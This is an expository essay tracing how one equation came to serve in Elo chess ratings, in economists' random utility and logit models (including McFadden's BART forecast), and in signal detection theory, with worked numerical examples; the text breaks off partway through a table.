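An expected score counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so 0.76 means an average of 76 points from 100 games, however they divide into wins and draws. Apart from its treatment of draws, the rating model is the Bradley–Terry model in larger units, with a gap of 1 between latent scores equal to about 174 rating points.

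The 400 in the formula is a rounded number. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, explains in the University at Buffalo course notes *Chess Ratings* (2024) that an expected score of exactly 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, requires a gap of 191 points. A 200-point gap gives odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16 to 1, and an expected score of 76%, which Elo accepted as close enough to 75%.

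After a game or a tournament, the system updates each player's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

K determines how much a single game counts. In Elo's time the US federation normally used 32, and FIDE used 10 for established international players. Suppose a 1600 player meets an 1800 player, with K at 32 for both. The 1600 player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24.

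| Result for the 1600 player | Actual minus expected score | Change in rating | New ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 | +24.3 | 1624 and 1776 |
| Draw | 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26 | +8.3 | 1608 and 1792 |
| Loss | 0 − 0.24 = −0.24 | −7.7 | 1592 and 1808 |

If the 1600 player wins, the gap shrinks from 200 points to 151, and that player's expected score in a rematch rises from 24% to about 30%. If the original gap was right, the points gained and lost balance in the long run, because a 24% chance of gaining 24.3 points offsets a 76% chance of losing 7.7. If the gap was too wide, the lower-rated player gains points on average until it is about right.

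*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that this update is a standard way of fitting the logistic model one game at a time. After each game, the two ratings move a small step in the direction that would have made the result more probable. Zermelo's method fits all the games together and weights old and new games equally, whereas in Elo's system old games gradually lose influence, which suits a federation whose players are improving or aging.

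### What Elo claimed for a rating

Elo considered a player's performance in a single game an abstraction that nobody could measure objectively. It consisted of all the judgments, decisions and actions the player made during the game. He thought a panel of experts might mark every move, as judges do in gymnastics, but only crudely. He could, however, measure a player's results over many games, together with the opponents' ratings.

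So the standard deviation of 200 points is the unit of Elo's scale, like the scatter in Thurstone's Case V, and not something he found by measuring performances. The level of the scale is also a convention. Elo set 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it, and he accepted that other numbers would have done as well. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. He also left the meaning of "strength" open, saying that a rating system should estimate competitors' relative strengths however one chose to define the word.

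Ratings are also rough estimates. Elo compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick swaying in the wind. He calculated that a rating based on 30 games has a standard error of about 52 points, and one based on 15 games, 73 points.

### Results that nobody votes on

This resembles Thurstone's work on handwriting, but the data are different in kind. When 75% of students call one crime worse than another, the result consists of their opinions, whereas the rules of chess determine who won a game, even if spectators think the loser played more beautifully. Prejudice therefore can't raise a player's rating in the way that a shared liking for blue ink could raise the score of a page of handwriting.

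The rules of chess determine who won a game, but not who is the stronger player. When we call a 1600 player's win over an 1800 player an upset, we are making a claim about how other games between them would go, most of which they will never play.

This means that ratings can be tested against results. Before Anatoly Karpov played Viktor Korchnoi in 1974, Karpov's rating was 70 points higher, so he was expected to score 14.4 points from 24 games. He scored 12.5, a difference well within the range of chance. One match is weak evidence, but Elo also collected 4,795 games from open tournaments in Milwaukee between 1961 and 1964 and grouped them by the gap between the players' ratings. The lower-rated players were expected to score 1,256 points in total, and they scored 1,268. The largest error was for gaps of 151 to 200 rating points, where they scored 314.5 against an expected 284. For gaps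 of 301 to 350 rating points, they scored 62 against an expected 61.4.

*Chess Ratings*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, reprints a passage from a 1990 book in which the mathematician John Beasley called Elo's statistical testing unsatisfactory to the point of being meaningless. The Milwaukee figures seem better than that, since they show that players with higher ratings won about as often as the formula predicted. But ratings could pass this test even if strength were only a convenient average of several different skills, so the test doesn't establish that strength is one quantity.

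### Ratings belong to a pool

Game results determine only the rating differences between players who are connected by games, and the overall level of ratings can drift even within one group of players, or rating pool. A rating of 2400 may therefore mean different things in different federations or decades, so it does not measure a fixed property of a player.

Suppose a junior enters a pool at 1200, improves to 1800 and then gives up chess. If both players in every game have the same K, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the junior has taken 600 points out of the pool. If 60 opponents shared the loss equally, each of their ratings would fall by 10 points even though their play hadn't changed. Elo called this deflation and recommended countermeasures such as bonus points for exceptional results and a higher K for new players. Too many bonus points would cause inflation, so the administrator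 has to judge how many are enough. Beasley thought Elo's claim to have stabilised the scale in this way was a delusion.

Deflation harms the forecasts only because it is uneven. Players who often meet improving juniors lose more points than players who don't. The COVID-19 pandemic made this worse, because FIDE rates only games played in person, and most of these stopped while young players kept improving online. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), another set of Regan's course notes, reports that FIDE's statistician, Jeff Sonas, found the accuracy of the ratings had been declining since long before the pandemic, mainly below 2000. It also reports that in March 2024 FIDE raised every rating between 1000 and 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a 1000 player moved to 1400 and a 1900 player moved to 1940.

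FIDE's correction changed the unit of the scale as well as its level. Players rated 1600 and 1800 moved to 1760 and 1880, which shrank the gap between them from 200 points to 120 and lowered the stronger player's expected score from 76% to 67%. Neither player had become better or worse. The correction was not arbitrary, because FIDE had decided from results that the old gaps overstated favourites' chances. But it would make no sense to correct the masses of a set of weights because people had been confusing them more often.

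Ratings from separate pools can also differ at the same moment. Regan finds that ratings on the website Chess.com are more than 200 points higher overall than FIDE's. The two systems have different starting points and cover different kinds of chess, so the gap needn't mean that either is wrong.

Comparing players across eras is harder still. In a debate among chess historians in the 1980s, preserved in letters in Winter's collection, W. D. Rubinstein found it strange that the Soviet Union, with 270 million people to search for chess talent, had no current player rated as high as José Raúl Capablanca at his peak around 1920. Ken Whyld's account of ratings explains how this could happen. "Elo's figures measure competitive ability, not the quality of play", he wrote, by which he meant a player's standing among contemporaries. An Olympic champion of fifty years ago might deserve the same rating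 as today's champion, although the old winning time would not qualify for today's race. Whyld thought that Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, would be well down the list today if he played exactly as he did in 1858.

Some other letter-writers thought careful work could put the eras on one scale. Players' careers overlap, so a chain of games connects Morphy to the present. But each link compares an older player with a younger one, so using it requires knowing how much the older player has declined. Elo had a curve for how a player's strength typically rises and falls with age. A small error in that curve would recur at every link, and no one could detect it from the results alone.

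### The advantage of moving first

In chess, White has an advantage from moving first. Elo put the average score in master games at about 57% for White and 43% for Black, which is what the rating formula predicts for a 50-point rating advantage. So a 1600 player who meets an 1800 player should expect to score about 30% with White and 19% with Black. The formula doesn't account for color and gives 24% for both.

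Statisticians can correct for White's advantage by adding a term to the equation, and Glickman says that this has become standard. Elo left it out because most players get White about half the time and he thought the extra bookkeeping wasn't worth it. The advantage is only weak evidence against the view that ratings measure strength. A balance with one arm slightly longer than the other also favours one side, and we can correct for that without doubting that the weights have masses.

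### When styles go in circles

A rock-paper-scissors pattern is a more serious problem, because no single list of strengths can fit it, even with a correction for colour. Balduzzi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind give an example from the board game Go, involving two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves. The researchers fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five others.

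| Pairing | Actual win rate | Forecast from Elo ratings | Forecast from the extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended model gives each program two more numbers that describe its style, which allow the model to represent a cycle. It did much better, but some improvement was inevitable with 16 extra numbers and only 28 pairings among the eight programs.

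Cycles also make ratings depend on who else is in the pool. In the rock-paper-scissors example with win rates of 75%, all three players had equal ratings. If a second Scissors player joins, and everyone plays everyone else equally often, Rock's average score rises to 58% and Paper's falls to 42%. Rock now has the highest rating and Paper the lowest, even though nobody's play has changed and Paper still beats Rock three times out of four.

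It's harder to say how common real cycles are among human players. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) reports that about 12.4% of groups of three professional tennis players in the men's game, and 13.9% in the women's, were cyclic, meaning that each player had the better record against the next, and the third against the first. Chance alone can produce many such cycles. If three equal players each played one another once, the result would be cyclic a quarter of the time. Even with win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, which fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, single meetings would produce a cycle 11% of the time. Many tennis players meet only a few times, so these percentages don't show how many of the cycles would remain after a hundred more matches.

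*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) sorted human games by the players' ratings and found a pattern shaped like a spinning top, with cycles most extensive at middling levels and rarer towards the top and bottom. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites this study as evidence that Elo's assumptions fail even in chess, the game he designed the system for. But the spinning top has a long vertical axis, and players far enough up it beat those far below, so cycles among players of similar ability are compatible with a large difference in strength between a beginner and a master.

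### Consistent order, unequal distances

Games can fail to fit Elo's formula even when they have no cycles, because the formula also requires the odds to multiply along every chain of players. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) distinguishes this requirement from the weaker one that the players have a consistent order.

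Suppose player A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, because each player has the advantage over those below. But if they all play each other equally often, B has the highest average score, 70% against A's 55%, and so gets the highest Elo rating. The ratings therefore favor B over A, even though A wins 55% of their games.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an erratic player has more upsets in both directions. Thurstone's discriminal dispersions served a similar purpose for handwriting, and he too warned against assuming they were all equal.

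They tried their method on 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess website Lichess, and on 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players often say that one style beats another. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the results mainly followed a consistent order. StarCraft looked less orderly, even among pairs with more than 200 games. This is good evidence that a single ordering explains much of the results in chess, at least among strong players. The data included almost nothing about club players, and people who play each other 80 times are probably well matched.

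*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real game results and rejected it for all eight with extremely high confidence. With enough games, though, a test will detect even a tiny departure from the model, so these rejections don't by themselves show that the model is badly wrong. Part of the misfit may have come from players improving or declining, because the test assumed fixed strengths. The study found signs of such changes, and of changes in who played whom. Elo expected players' strengths to change, and his update rule allows for it.

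### Checking the ratings against the moves

Chess engines, computer programs that play far better than any human, offer a more direct way to measure playing strength than Elo had. Regan puts the best engines' ratings at over 3600, while only 13 people have ever reached 2800. An engine can assess a player's moves without using the game's result, so researchers can check whether higher-rated players choose better moves.

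Regan's two main measures are the percentage of moves that match the engine's first choice and the average amount by which a player's moves fall short of the engine's best move, with errors scaled according to the position. He grouped games from 2010 to 2019 by the players' ratings and plotted both measures. The average error fell in an almost straight line as ratings rose, with an R² of 0.986, so the line accounted for 98.6% of the variation between the groups.

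This is the best evidence for the strength reading of chess ratings, because it comes from a different instrument rather than from consistency within one set of comparisons. Ratings depend only on results, and the engine's assessment depends only on moves. If higher-rated players had won by intimidating their opponents or choosing weak ones, there would have been no reason for the quality of their moves to rise so steadily with rating. Whyld was right that ratings are calculated from competitive success, but among players of the same period, success and quality of play are closely correlated.

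However, the 98.6% figure applies to averages over many players. Individual players with the same rating could still differ a great deal in the quality of their moves. A player might also steer games into complicated positions where everyone makes mistakes, and so score badly on Regan's measures but win because the opponents make more mistakes.

The engine is also less useful for judging the distances between ratings than their order. In the same data from 2010 to 2019, the percentage of moves matching the engine's first choice followed a curve. After FIDE's correction in 2024, that percentage followed a straight line, which Regan called "letter-perfect", but the average error now curved below 1800. Regan believes that both measures should follow straight lines if the ratings are right, and both came close with Chess.com's ratings, but the rules of chess don't require either to be straight.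 Hevner had the same difficulty when her two methods of judging handwriting gave the specimens the same order but different spacing.

An engine's evaluations also cannot completely override game results. If a balance shows that a volunteer has picked the lighter weight, the volunteer is wrong. But if a player kept beating everyone with moves that the engine rated poorly, chess players would not conclude that the losers were stronger. They would want to know what the engine's evaluations missed about playing against people.

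## How did the same equation come to measure taste?

Unlike the winner of a chess game, the coffee a shopper should buy isn't determined by rules. When economists adopted Thurstone's equation, they had to work out what the scores represented and why similar people choose differently. In their version, the random utility model, a person chooses the option with the highest utility (a number for how much the person wants it), but the researcher can observe only part of that utility.

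### Hats, shoes and overcoats

Thurstone took the first step after his friend Henry Schultz, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggested that he use psychological experiments to trace an indifference curve, a line on a graph joining combinations of goods that a person finds equally attractive. As Moscati recounts in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), economists had reasoned about such curves for decades without testing them on anyone.

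In 1930 Thurstone presented one woman with imaginary bundles of goods. She might start with eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, and then compare that bundle with more than 200 other combinations. He marked the combinations she preferred with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign, and drew the curve between the two regions. Fechner's law fitted her answers better than any other psychological formula, so he wrote her satisfaction with x₁ hats and x₂ pairs of shoes as

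satisfaction = k₁ log x₁ + k₂ log x₂,

where k₁ and k₂ show how much she cares about each good. If she cares about them equally, eight hats and eight pairs of shoes are as good as four hats and sixteen pairs. Thurstone estimated the constants from her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats. He then used them to predict her curves for shoes and overcoats, and they matched her answers well.

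The score was one person's satisfaction with a bundle, and there was no proper error term. Some of her answers fell on the wrong side of the curve, and Thurstone discounted them to keep the curve smooth.

Economists were unimpressed when Thurstone presented the study to the Econometric Society in 1932. One objected that people may not do what they tell a questioner they would do, and another doubted that anyone could measure satisfaction. By then, many theorists wanted either to use utility only to rank bundles of goods or to drop it and work from observed purchases.

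In *The Prediction of Choice* (1945), Thurstone considered how to predict the number of people in a group who will make each of several items their first choice, given how much the group likes each one. Average liking isn't enough, because the result also depends on how much people disagree. Suppose three dishes have the same average appeal, but liking for oysters has a standard deviation of 3 and liking for each of the other two has a standard deviation of 1. If all three follow independent normal curves, diners split evenly between any two dishes. But when all three are offered, 43% choose oysters and only 29% choose each of the others, because more people like oysters very much. The score now measured an item's average appeal in a group, and the scatter measured disagreement among the group's members.

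### Luce's choice axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the probabilities of choice and left out satisfactions and internal values. Suppose half of a café's customers order coffee, a quarter order tea and a quarter order juice. If the juice runs out, Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of coffee to tea to stay at two to one, so coffee's share becomes two-thirds and tea's one-third. In general, as Hamilton and colleagues set out, the probability of choosing an option from a smaller set is its probability in the full set divided by the sum of the full-set probabilities of the options in the smaller set. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

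If Luce's axiom holds, each option has a positive number, and its probability of being chosen is that number divided by the sum of the numbers for all the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Dagsvik (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Qualitative Choice Behavior*, counts 17 separate probabilities to estimate for all the possible menus from four options, but under the axiom three numbers determine them all.

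Luce's axiom can apply to perception as well as taste. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematics paper, illustrates his model with people ranking shades of red by brightness and chocolate chip cookies by preference. In the model, each item has a fixed weight, and only the person's choice is random. Luce didn't have to explain whether someone who chose the lower-weighted item had misjudged it or briefly preferred it.

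### One person wavering, or many people differing

Economists had usually treated variation as a nuisance. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in *Decisiones económicas* (2001), a Spanish translation of his Nobel lecture, that they modelled a market as though one representative consumer did all the buying. The error term covered any mismatch with the data, which they attributed to faulty measurement or to the consumer's mistakes in pursuing the best bundle.

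In 1936, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen proposed a model closer to Thurstone's original idea. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) describes how the model places the variation within a single consumer, who cannot immediately tell which of two bundles is better and so has some probability of picking each. Only a consumer with plenty of time to decide would behave as the standard theory assumed. Other economists almost completely ignored the model until the 1950s.

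Jacob Marschak brought the work of Thurstone and Luce into economics in 1960. He and H. D. Block proved that choices obeying Luce's axiom could always have come from people who maximise utilities with a random part. The score became average utility, and the random part became a component of utility instead of an error in measuring it.

That still left open whether the randomness was within people or between them. In Case II of his 1927 law, Thurstone had already replaced one observer's many judgments with single judgments by many observers. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) explains why this suited economists. The choice probabilities are the same whether one person draws new utilities at random for each choice or the researcher picks a person at random for each choice from a population whose utilities are fixed but differ from person to person. Only the second description fits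 economists' usual assumption that people have stable preferences.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) says that a person's choice is random in the psychologists' models, whereas in McFadden's it is fully determined but the researcher lacks the information to predict it.

| Stage | What the score is | Why choices vary |
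|---|---|---|
| Thurstone, 1927 | An item's position on a psychological scale | The item's effect varies between occasions or observers |
| Thurstone, 1931 | One person's satisfaction with a bundle | Anomalies, which he smoothed over |
| Thurstone, 1945 | An item's average appeal in a group | People like different things |
| Luce, 1959 | A weight that fixes the odds | Choosing is a matter of chance |
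| Block and Marschak, 1960 | Average utility | Utility has a random part |
| McFadden, from 1965 | Utility predicted from what the researcher has measured | The researcher has not measured everything people care about |

Economists rarely had to defend treating the error term as taste, because they usually saw each person choose only once. Dagsvik lists what the term may contain: features of the options that the researcher hasn't recorded, unrecorded differences between people, faulty measurements, a wrongly specified equation and people's own difficulty in judging what an option is worth to them. A researcher can seldom separate these with one choice per person, so treating the whole error term as taste is an assumption.

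### From hidden utilities to the logit formula

McFadden's model keeps Thurstone's rule that the higher value wins but changes the shape of the scatter. Write the utility of option A as

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A),

where V(A) is the part the researcher can predict and ε(A) is the part that the researcher treats as random. Option B has the same form. Suppose the two random parts are independent and both follow the extreme-value distribution, in which the chance of a value no greater than x is

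exp(−exp(−x)).

Its curve is humped like the normal curve but has a longer tail on the high side. To find the chance that A has the higher utility, first suppose that U(A) equals some number t. B then loses if ε(B) is less than t − V(B). Writing b for exp(V(B)), the chance of this is

exp(−b × exp(−t)).

We also need to know how likely U(A) is to be close to t. Writing a for exp(V(A)) and differentiating the distribution gives the density

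a × exp(−t) × exp(−a × exp(−t)).

Multiplying the two expressions gives the density for both things happening together:

a × exp(−t) × exp(−(a + b) × exp(−t)).

The last step is to add this up over every possible t. If we write z for exp(−t), the total becomes the area under the curve a × exp(−(a + b)z) for all positive z, which is a / (a + b). So

P(A chosen) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))].

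This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the predictable part of utility as the latent score. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option, and the formula becomes Luce's rule, which economists call the logit formula.

*Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), a textbook, credits McFadden with also proving the converse, that the logit formula implies extreme-value errors. Dagsvik's statement of the result requires more than two options and errors that are independent and identically distributed. Paired comparisons alone therefore can't establish that the hidden part of utility has an extreme-value distribution. Economists chose this distribution largely because it gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities. With three or more options, normal errors leave an integral that was hard to evaluate on 1970s computers.

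### Scoring an option nobody has tried

Thurstone gave each specimen of handwriting its own score, so he could not forecast how people would judge a specimen they had never seen. McFadden's solution grew out of a request in 1965 from Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, who asked him to help analyse how California's highway department chose freeway routes. He made the utility of a route depend on its construction cost, its length and the parkland and open space it would take. He could then estimate from the data how much weight the department gave to each. Cottingham finished her thesis before his computer program worked, but he later used the model on her data.

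McFadden called this conditional logit. A simple version for commuters might be

V = −0.04 × minutes − 0.2 × dollars.

These weights are invented, but a researcher would estimate them by finding the values that make the commuters' actual choices most probable. Suppose commuters can drive or take a bus, and the city opens a railway.

| Option | Minutes | Cost | V | Share before the railway | Share after |
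|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $6 | −2.4 | 50% | 31% |
| Bus | 50 | $2 | −2.4 | 50% | 31% |
| Train | 35 | $4 | −2.2 | none | 38% |

The model can score the train even if nobody has ridden it. The weights also show that these commuters value their time at $12 an hour, because an extra minute lowers utility as much as paying an extra 20 cents.

The method assumes that people care about the new option only through attributes the researcher has measured on the old ones. If commuters dislike underground stations, data on cars and buses won't show it.

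### The BART forecast

McFadden tested the method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway that San Francisco was building in the early 1970s. His team surveyed commuters before it opened and again in 1975, once it was running. The *Decisiones económicas* lecture compares the predictions with the choices of 631 people.

| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Standard error | Actual share |
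|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 points | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 10.7 points | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 points | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 points | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%, from a model that treated travel between zones rather like gravity between planets. McFadden's forecast was much better, although its error of only 0.1 points was partly luck, since the standard error was 2.5. The team estimated the weights from travel before BART opened, but the table uses the options each commuter had afterwards. It therefore tests how well the model predicted choices, but not whether anyone could have foreseen the fares and timetables.

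The model was worse at identifying individual riders. It predicted that 40 of the 631 commuters would use BART, and 39 did. But it assigned those 39 people an average probability of riding of only 29%, compared with 4% for the people who drove alone. The total was accurate largely because errors about individuals cancelled out.

McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that his team had been right partly "for the wrong reasons". For example, they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so had given too little importance to reaching BART by car or bus.

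Forecasts from taste models can be checked against what people actually do. BART's own planners expected 258,500 riders in 1975, but Melvin Webber reports in Access Magazine that the actual number was 131,400. Their forecast was wrong, whatever one thinks utility is. Sales figures can test product forecasts in the same way. Ridership can test a forecast, but it can't show whether commuters should have taken the train.

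### Coffees that don't exist

Marketing researchers use conjoint analysis to study products that aren't yet on sale. They describe hypothetical products that differ in several attributes, ask people to choose between them and estimate how much each attribute contributes to utility.

Suppose a company is considering a fair-trade label for its coffee. When people choose between two unlabelled bags at $6 and $8, 73% take the cheaper one. When they choose between a labelled bag at $8 and an unlabelled one at $6, they split evenly. Under the logit formula, a 73% share means a utility gap of 1, so $2 is worth 1 unit of utility. The even split means the label is also worth 1 unit. The company can now forecast a choice it never offered. A labelled bag at $7 is half a unit ahead of an unlabelled one at $6, so about 62% of people should choose it.

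Best–worst scaling gets more comparisons from each question. A researcher might show someone four possible features of a coffee (a fair-trade label, a resealable bag, a darker roast and free delivery) and ask which matters most and which matters least. If the person picks the label as most important and free delivery as least, those two answers settle five of the six pairs. Only the order of the bag and the roast remains unknown. The five results aren't independent, though, because one careless answer would affect several of them.

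Both methods rely on imaginary choices, which economists had objected to in Thurstone's study of hats and shoes. McFadden came to see such choices more favourably, writing in Access Magazine that well-designed hypothetical questions help researchers understand how people perceive new products and forecast demand much better. Researchers can address the economists' objection by comparing the answers with what people buy when the product goes on sale.

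### Debussy or Beethoven

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu raised a still influential objection to Luce's axiom, which *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) reprints. A listener choosing between a recording of Debussy's quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony picks Debussy with probability 3/5. The listener also picks Debussy with probability 3/5 over a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The listener is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

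These results give Debussy a weight of 3 and each Beethoven recording a weight of 2, so when all three are on offer, Luce's axiom puts the probability of choosing Debussy at 3/7, or 43%. Someone who preferred Debussy to either Beethoven recording would then probably choose Beethoven, just because the shop had stocked a second version. More plausibly, Debussy stays at 60% and the two Beethovens get 20% each. Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have confirmed this.

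This problem does not show up in the paired comparisons. People choose Debussy over each Beethoven at odds of 3 to 2 and choose evenly between the two Beethovens, so the odds multiply exactly as Bradley–Terry requires. A model can fit every pair perfectly and still fail when people choose from three options. The invented railway example has the same weakness, because the train took equal shares from car and bus although a train is more like a bus.

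Luce defended the axiom in 1977 as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for consistent choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) supports him by proving that the axiom amounts to a standard consistency condition on choices without chance, plus a rule for how probabilities change when the set of options shrinks. But Debreu's listener seems sensible. Someone who is in the mood for Beethoven on two evenings out of five, and doesn't mind who conducts, has no reason to want Beethoven more often just because a second recording is available.

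Economists responded by changing their assumptions about the random part of utility. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the axiom's restriction "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and allowed the random parts to be correlated across similar options. Nested logit groups similar options, so that a listener in effect chooses a composer and then a recording.

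Mixed logit instead lets the weights on attributes differ between people. Suppose 60% of listeners nearly always want Debussy and 40% nearly always want Beethoven. Each group can obey Luce's axiom, but a second Beethoven recording draws its listeners from the first, leaving shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. Across the whole population, the odds of choosing Debussy over the first Beethoven rise from 3 to 2 to 3 to 1. The mixed model is the purest form of the taste reading because it treats the variation that Luce left unexplained as a difference in taste.

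McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes. This flexibility requires more computation, usually by simulation, and makes a good fit less informative, because the mixed logit could have fitted choices generated by almost any such model.

The problem persists in AI systems that choose from a list. Many of them turn scores into probabilities with softmax, the same formula as Luce's. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) describes how near-duplicate options then take probability from the others, and proposes a way to discount the duplicates.

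### Strong preferences or less noise?

As with Thurstone's scale, the unit of a logit score depends on spread, in this case the spread of the hidden utilities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the formula with a multiplier on utility that is inversely proportional to this spread. As the multiplier grows, choices become more predictable, until everyone with the same recorded characteristics picks the same option.

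Researchers can estimate only the product of the multiplier and the utilities from data on choices. The commuters in the earlier example lost 0.04 units of utility for each extra minute and 0.2 for each extra dollar. In a second city, a researcher estimates weights of 0.02 and 0.1. If two routes there cost the same and one is 20 minutes quicker, 60% of commuters choose the quicker one, compared with 69% in the first city. People in the second city may care half as much about both time and money, or they may care just as much but things the researcher didn't record, such as weather and parking, vary twice as much.

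The ratio of the weights avoids this problem. Commuters in both cities value an hour at $12, whichever explanation is right, so a price in dollars is easier to compare between groups than a utility score. Calculating such a price requires an attribute, such as money, that people trade against the others, and a table of paired comparisons alone doesn't include one.

### Can a choice be a mistake?

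In the basic theory, people choose the option with the highest total utility, including the part the researcher cannot see. If a commuter takes a bus that is slower and more expensive than the train, something else about the bus must appeal to her, such as a friend who rides it. No single choice can be a mistake, because the theory counts whatever led to the choice as part of what she wanted. The *Decisiones económicas* lecture calls the theory almost a tautology, up to a point. It quotes a 1912 textbook by Frank Taussig, which says that even people who buy foolish things think at the time that they have a desire to satisfy.

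Patterns of choice can still contradict the theory. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Anyone with a consistent ranking can make at most two of these three choices, so in any population of such people, the percentages making each choice can add up to at most 200%. McFadden's general condition is that no list of choices can have a higher total probability than the largest number of them that one consistent person could make. If one-third of customers rank the coffees A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each coffee beats the next 67% of the time even though every customer is consistent. But the 75% cycle used earlier for rock-paper-scissors adds up to 225%, so no mixture of customers with consistent rankings could produce it.

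Amos Tversky looked for cycles in individual people's choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step along the list raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Many of his volunteers chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked nearly the same. They chose the better chance when they compared the two ends of the list, where the difference in chances was plain, so their choices formed a cycle.

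Tversky had picked his eight volunteers from a larger group because they showed signs of this tendency, so we can't infer from the experiment how common it is. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that chance could explain the cycles of all but one volunteer. Even a real cycle would show only that the choices are inconsistent, not which of them was the mistake.

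Another test is to add a worse option to the menu. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group was also offered a less attractive pen. Only 2% took it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%. A random utility model doesn't allow this rise if people's utilities stay the same, because anyone who would choose the nice pen from three rewards would also choose it from two. Mixed logit can't explain it either. Because the groups contained different people, each would need about 190 people for a ten-point rise to reach two standard errors. However, many other experiments have found the same kind of effect.

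One explanation is that the plain pen changed how people saw the nice one. In Access Magazine, McFadden calls such effects "mistakes in perception" and notes that people respond more to parking charges than to the falling value of their cars. He also thinks people learn habits that protect them from such mistakes, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting their eyes. Forecasts that assume self-interest can therefore be roughly right even when people don't reason that way.

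A forecast can be right, however, without measuring what benefits people. Suppose a commuter drives because she overlooks $5 a day in wear on her car. The model will correctly predict that she drives, and a traffic count would confirm it, but the model will treat her as someone who likes driving enough to pay its full cost. To find out whether the train would suit her better, someone would have to show her the full cost and see whether she changes her mind.

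## When does a comparison have a right answer?

If a commuter chooses to drive because she overlooks $5 a day in wear on her car, she has made a mistake about money that a garage bill could prove, but a bill can't show she is wrong to drive because she likes it. Her recorded choices would look the same in both cases and fit the same equation. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what question she was answering and whether anything besides her choice could settle it.

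### The experimenter's answer key

Robert Bush, Eugene Galanter and R. Duncan Luce, the psychologist who proposed the choice axiom, formalized this distinction in a 1963 chapter that classified choice experiments. They separated experiments in which the experimenter has an *identification function*, a rule that assigns a correct response to each thing presented, from those without one.

Suppose a listener hears two tones and says which was louder. The experimenter set the volumes, so she can mark each answer right or wrong, tell the listener the score and pay for correct answers. If a diner tastes two desserts and says which he would rather have, the experimenter can record his answer but has nothing to mark it against. She could pay him to say "cake", but then he would have a reason to say it even if he preferred the other dessert.

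Whether an identification function exists depends on the question as well as the items. "Which dessert contains more sugar?" has a right answer, but "Which tone is more pleasant?" doesn't. The rule for which answer is correct also can't be based on the responses themselves. If an experimenter counted whichever dessert most diners chose as correct, an "incorrect" answer would just be a minority choice.

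### Sensitivity and bias

An answer key also lets the experimenter separate two causes of mistakes, low *sensitivity* and *bias*. Sensitivity is how well a judge can tell the items apart, and bias is a tendency to give one response whatever the items are. This method is called signal detection theory, and psychologists adopted it from work on radar in the 1950s.

Suppose the first tone is louder in half the trials and the second in the other half. As in Thurstone's model, the difference the listener hears varies from trial to trial and is normally distributed. Its mean is +1 when the first tone is louder and −1 when the second is, with a standard deviation of 1. An unbiased listener says "first" whenever the difference is above zero. A biased listener might say "first" whenever it is above −1, and so choose the second tone only when it seems clearly louder.

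| Listener | Says "first" when the first is louder | Says "first" when the second is louder | Correct overall | Sensitivity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2.00 | 0 |
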